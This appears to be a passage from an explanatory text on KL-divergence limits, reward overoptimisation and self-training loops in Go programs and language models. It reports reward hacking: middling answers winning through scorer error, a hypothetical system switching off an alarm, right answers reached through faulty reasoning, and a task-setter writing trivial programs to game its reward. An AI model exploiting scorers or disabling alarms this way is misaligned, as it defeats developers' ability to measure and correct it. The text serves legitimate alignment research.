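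Independence between the reward's error and an answer's quality is a strong condition that probably fails in practice. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. Even if the noise averages zero at every level of quality, when it is large enough, nearly all of the highest scores go to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under strong optimisation, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

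KL divergence is also a better safeguard than total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 on this distance lets a model move 10% of its probability onto the highest-scoring action, however rare that action was. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are reward-maximising ones, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the people. KL divergence at least increases more when the action was rarer. Raising an action's probability to 10% gives a KL divergence of 1.1 nats if it started at one in a million and 22.7 nats if it started at one in 10¹⁰⁰, and any KL limit rules out the increase if it started at zero.

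Some researchers would rather improve the reward. In the discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, an Alignment Forum post, one commenter calls staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and would prefer to capture more accurately what designers care about and optimise that. A better reward would help with every problem described here, but designers use the penalty because they expect some error to remain in whatever reward they choose.

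### An imitator that asks for help

The gap between the imitator and people would not matter if developers could penalize the model for departing from what people themselves would do. A commenter on LessWrong's post about the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, makes this point but concedes that nobody can do it. As the next best option, Cohen and colleagues propose penalizing departures from the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which underestimates the demonstrator's probabilities and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help.

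This imitator keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the demonstrator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose three descriptions remain, and a system can continue, stop or switch off an alarm:

| | Continue | Stop | Switch off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Second description | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Third description | 65% | 34% | 1% |
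| Cautious imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% |

The bottom row adds up to 90%, so the imitator asks a person the remaining 10% of the time. An imitator that averaged the three descriptions would switch off the alarm about 1% of the time, and a reward-seeker could learn to do so more often.

If the true description of the people is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A model's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a model within a KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the people. The limit also rules out anything the people would never do, because the imitator gives it probability zero. However, a model can be close to the people and still far from the imitator. If the second description were the true one, a perfect copy of the people would be infinitely far from the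 imitator, because it would sometimes switch off the alarm. The designer can make the set as likely as they choose to contain the true description by making the rule for discarding descriptions lenient enough.

The imitator requests help less often as it learns. Even over an unlimited lifetime, the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of requesting help is finite, so that probability can reach 10% only a finite number of times. The reward-seeking model may also need help whenever no available action would keep it close enough to the imitator.

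Nobody knows how to build this system. Like the ideal Bayesian imitator, it would have to consider every possible program. A program that describes human behaviour would be very long, so it would start with a tiny weight. To keep it, the rule would have to be so loose that it also kept a vast number of other programs, any of which could block an action. A practical substitute might be to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

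A working version would still share a weakness of KL limits, which can let a model often do things that people do only rarely. If people do something once in a million times, a limit of 5.91 nats from their own behaviour allows a model to do it 48% of the time. The stronger guarantee covers only things the demonstrators would never do, and some of those may be valuable. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to permit "decently-superhuman performance", but acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could keep a system from reaching its full ability.

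## Go programs and language models that train on their own output

A limit measured from a base policy works only if that policy stays fixed. Many AI systems train in rounds, each using the output of the previous round's model, so the base policy keeps changing. Go programs went furthest with this approach, eventually training without any human data.

### AlphaGo's human start

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. The program began by imitating human experts. According to the lecture slides *AlphaGo* (McAllester, 2017), a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server predicted the experts' moves 57.0% of the time, up from a previous best of 44.4%.

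A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The trained copy beat the original imitator in more than 80% of games, a gap of about 240 rating points. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against the previous leading Go program. Playing against a mixture of older versions may keep a program from changing repeatedly without improving, as a checkers program did in 1959.

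DeepMind used this stronger network to generate 30 million more positions, each from a different game, and trained a second network on them to predict the winner. Monte Carlo tree search then combined the parts. The search favored moves that the network trained to imitate people rated as likely, but this preference for a move weakened each time the search returned to it. Human habits therefore affected which moves the search tried first more than which move it chose. The version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739.

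### A network that copies its own search

AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned without any human games. It started with the rules of Go and a network that played at random. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how it improved by repeating a loop:

1. In each position, the network gives move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win. A tree search uses both to look ahead, and returns new probabilities π that usually favour much stronger moves.
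2. The program plays a full game against itself, drawing its moves from π. The rules decide the winner, z.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner and the search's choices. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing, it minimises (z − v)² − Σ π ln p.
4. The improved network guides the next search.

The second part of that formula is the cross-entropy loss from ordinary imitation, with the search in place of a human demonstrator. A perfect imitator is no better than its demonstrator, but here the demonstrator is the imitator plus a search, so it improves whenever the imitator does. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 5% and the search raises it to 40%. Once the network learns to give the move 40%, the next search can spend its time on the moves that follow.

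*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. After 40 days and about 29 million games, its rating was 5,185. It also beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's best players, by 89 games to 11. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's rating more than 1,500 points above the best human players. A gap that wide is hard to measure because the weaker player would expect to win only about one game in 5,600, but the result against Master leaves little doubt that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman.

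### Learning from worked solutions that reach the right answer

Language models can use a similar loop if something can check their answers. An early example is *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They gave a 6-billion-parameter model a few worked examples and a large set of problems with known answers but no worked solutions. The model wrote its own solutions, and the researchers kept those that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on them and repeated the process with the resulting model.

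On addition of numbers with up to five digits, a model trained with STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for the same model trained to answer without written steps. With the basic method, the model generally did badly on numbers of each length until it had learned to add numbers one digit shorter. On school mathematics, 36 rounds raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%. These school mathematics scores are low by current standards, but the gains came almost entirely from solutions that the model had written.

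In the basic loop, the model stops improving when it solves no new problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed, asked it for a solution, and trained it on that solution as if it had found it unaided. This sped up learning on addition but made little difference on school mathematics. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early tests such hints produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

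Singh and colleagues' method, ReST-EM, sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and 64 programs for each of 2,342 programming problems, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem for training. With Google's PaLM 2-L model, accuracy on new mathematics problems reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so the extra rounds helped slightly. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and performance fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests the model was overfitting to them.

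When Singh and colleagues trained the model on one solution to each of about 5,000 problems, it also did better with solutions it had written than with human ones. They suggest that its own solutions may be closer to the way it already writes.

### Checking proofs and programs by computer

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, is closer to AlphaGo Zero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how much work remains. A tree search tries the steps in Lean, a proof-checking language that rejects invalid ones. The network then improves by training on the proofs the search found.

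A Go program can start every training game from the same empty board, but a system learning mathematics needs many different problems. To train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements. Bad translations did no harm, because they were still precise statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, the system generated variants of the original problem and ran a new round of training on them.

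AlphaProof solved more problems when it used more computing. It solved 33.2% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 43.7% with 12 hours. Training on variants of each problem raised this to 58.3% but took 500 chip-days per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, but took two to three days for each.

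*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses no human-written problems. It trains one model to both set and solve programming tasks. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to find the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It gets a reward for each correct solution. For setting a task, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds, so the reward is highest for hard tasks that the solver sometimes gets right.

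Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that even this was optional. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points across tests of mathematics and programming. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best competing model trained on human-written problems, but the two began from different versions of the same base model. When both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B, training on human-written problems produced the larger gain, 4.5 points against 3.2.

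In R-Zero, a related system from 2025, one model writes questions and another answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct, with no outside checker. The table compares R-Zero with the other systems.

| System | What it generates | What checks the output | How long gains lasted | Human data that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Games | Rules of Go | Stronger after 40 days than after 3 | None |
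| STaR | Worked solutions | Known answers | 16 rounds on addition, 36 on school mathematics | Pre-training text, problems, answers and a few worked examples |
| ReST-EM | Worked solutions and programs | Known answers and software tests | Three rounds in mathematics, one in programming | Pre-training text, problems, answers and tests |
| AlphaProof | Formal problems and proofs | Lean | Throughout 80,000 chip-days of training | 300 billion tokens of text and code, 300,000 steps from human proofs, a million problems |
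| Absolute Zero | Programs and questions about them | Python | Beyond 200 training steps, except in the smallest model | Pre-training text and code |
| R-Zero | Questions and answers | Majority vote of the model's own answers | Four rounds in a 15-round test | Pre-training text |

### How small changes multiply over rounds

Suppose a model writes four answers to each question, a scorer picks the best, and the model trains until its answers have exactly the same distribution as the winning answers. Each answer from the new model is then like the best of four from the old one. In the second round, the best of four new answers is like the best of 16 original answers, because the best of 16 must also be the best in its own group of four. If the scorer never changes, each answer after k rounds is like the best of 4ᵏ from the original model.

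The next table uses the earlier best-of-n formulas. Its last column is for an answer that the original model gives once in a million attempts and that the scorer ranks highest.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | KL divergence from the original model, at most | Frequency of the one-in-a-million answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 4 | 0.64 nats | 1 in 250,000 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 3.17 nats | 1 in 15,600 |
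| 5 | Best of 1,024 | 5.93 nats | 1 in 980 |
| 10 | Best of 1,048,576 | 12.86 nats | 65% |
| 11 | Best of 4,194,304 | 14.25 nats | 98% |

Each round can make an answer at most four times as likely, so ten rounds can make it about a million times as likely. The KL divergence between one round's model and the next is at most 0.64 nats, or 6.4 when summed over ten rounds, but the divergence from the original model can reach 12.9 nats. Limiting how far each round moves from the previous one therefore doesn't keep the final model close to the original. To keep the total change over ten rounds within a factor of ten, each round would have to stay within a factor of 1.26.

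This multiplication also makes the loops useful. Drawing a million samples for every answer would take far too much computation, but ten rounds with four samples each can in principle achieve the same thing. The one-in-a-million answer could be a correct proof or a trick that fools the scorer.

Real loops differ from this calculation in two ways. The first applies when the scorer only marks answers right or wrong. In the idealised version of ReST-EM, each round multiplies an answer's probability by its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If 20% of answers are correct, the first round makes each correct answer five times as likely and removes the rest. A second round on the same problem changes nothing, because all the remaining answers have the same score. Later rounds matter only because the model copies imperfectly and because practice on some problems helps with others.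 With graded scores, each round continues to favour the better answers. If two answers start out equally likely and score 1 and 0.5, the better one is 1,024 times as likely as the other after ten rounds.

The other difference is that a very rare answer may never appear among the samples, so the model has no example of it to learn from. The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning on checked answers.

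Some systems include safeguards that do not necessarily prevent the drift. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied chains of symbolic puzzles) describes a training method with a KL penalty, but measures the penalty from the model at the start of each round rather than from the original model. STaR, ReST-EM and the robot model π∗0.6 restart from the original model in every round but still train on the latest model's output. With perfect copying, restarting would make no difference to the drift, but in practice it helps preserve other skills. Singh and colleagues found that restarting worked about as well as continuing from the last model on the programming problems, and much better on a different programming test.

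### Without a filter, rare outputs disappear

A loop with no filter can make a model worse, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, a new model learns exactly how often each kind of text appears in them, and the process repeats. A kind of text that makes up one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the first batch, and once it is absent, nothing in the loop can bring it back. After ten rounds, it has an 84% chance of having disappeared. In the remaining 16% of cases it has become about six times as common on average, so its expected frequency stays the same. Successive models therefore produce a narrower and more arbitrary selection of what the first one could write.

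If a checker filters the output and favours that kind of text enough to double its share in each round while it is rare, the chance of ever losing it falls to about 20%. Mixing original human text into every batch also helps, because a lost kind of text can then return. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) takes this approach, adding a small amount of human data to keep the loop from amplifying its own biases and errors.

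### When loops stall or reward mistakes

Even filtered loops often stop working. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in the fourth round and began to decline in the ninth. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists possible causes of such declines, including drift in the data, exploitation of the reward and errors that reinforce themselves.

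R-Zero's majority vote seems particularly vulnerable to the last of these. As in chess, a vote goes wrong when one mistake is more common than the right answer, and training on the result then makes that mistake more common. To keep the questions challenging, R-Zero also favours those on which about half of the answers agree, and the vote is less reliable on these than on questions where nearly all the answers agree.

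Like reinforcement learning, a loop that checks a model's answers against known ones can still reward faulty reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to collect more solutions, but they got more right answers reached by bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The written steps also became meaningless, and learning stalled. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that training like STaR's often makes a model's confidence a less reliable sign of whether it is right.

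Repetition can stall a loop as well. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), new questions can look different but exercise the same skills, and penalizing similar questions within one batch doesn't stop a model from returning to old ones in later batches. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that *Absolute Zero*'s task-setter tended to write trivial programs that return their input.

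Wang and colleagues try to detect the problem early. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. In their 15-round test, the gap fell to zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before it began to decline. They suggest stopping once the gap has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

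The model can still be drifting when the gap is zero. If the small model fits perfectly, the gap equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, and the two can cancel out. Suppose answers are split evenly between A and B in one round, and 75% are A in the next. The KL divergence is 0.13 nats, but entropy falls by the same amount, so the gap is zero. Random gibberish, by contrast, would register as a large gain. The measure therefore detects repetition better than it shows whether new material is useful.

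Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting improvement. First, setting and checking tasks must be easier than solving them, and the setter and checker must improve along with the solver. Second, the model's capacity, in parameters or in computing time per answer, must grow. Third, the loop must take in outside information, such as documents. The first condition explains how a model can learn from itself. In the earlier example of factoring, the model can multiply two primes and then practise recovering them from the product, without a human expert. But if the primes are far too large for it to factor, the answers look like random noise and it learns nothing.

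The third condition is probably too strict for some tasks. AlphaGo Zero improved for 40 days with no information beyond the rules of Go. Those rules identified the winner of every game without error, and self-play always supplied an opponent of the right strength. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language tasks often have neither a well-defined environment nor a reliable automatic check. AlphaProof's long training run suggests that language models can keep improving by training on their own output when they have a reliable automatic check and a large supply of varied problems.

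### What is left of the human starting point

In Go, the human starting point no longer limits how well programs play. Without seeing any human games, AlphaGo Zero discovered some strategies that people use, then abandoned them. After 10 hours of training, it favoured a weak opening move in the corner. After 47 hours, it favoured a corner sequence that human professionals often play, and it later switched to a new variation.

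Language models retain much more of their human training than Go programs do. AlphaProof can find proofs that nobody has written, but it writes them in a language designed by people and mostly uses definitions from a human-written library. Hubert and colleagues describe inventing new concepts as a future challenge. *Absolute Zero*'s models learned to write step-by-step plans as comments in their programs, as human programmers do, although they weren't specifically rewarded for doing so.

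A model trained on its own output can keep reasoning in a human form for many rounds, but it may need to keep seeing human examples. Throughout STaR's training on school mathematics, between 53% and 57% of the model's solutions had the same number of calculation steps as the human ones. When the numbers differed, the model usually took fewer steps, and it once solved a seven-step problem in a single step. Zelikman and colleagues generally kept human examples in the prompt. When they removed the examples after the first round, the model's reasoning grew steadily less like them.

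Reinforcement learning that checks only the answers can change the form of a model's reasoning faster. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with their method occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment".
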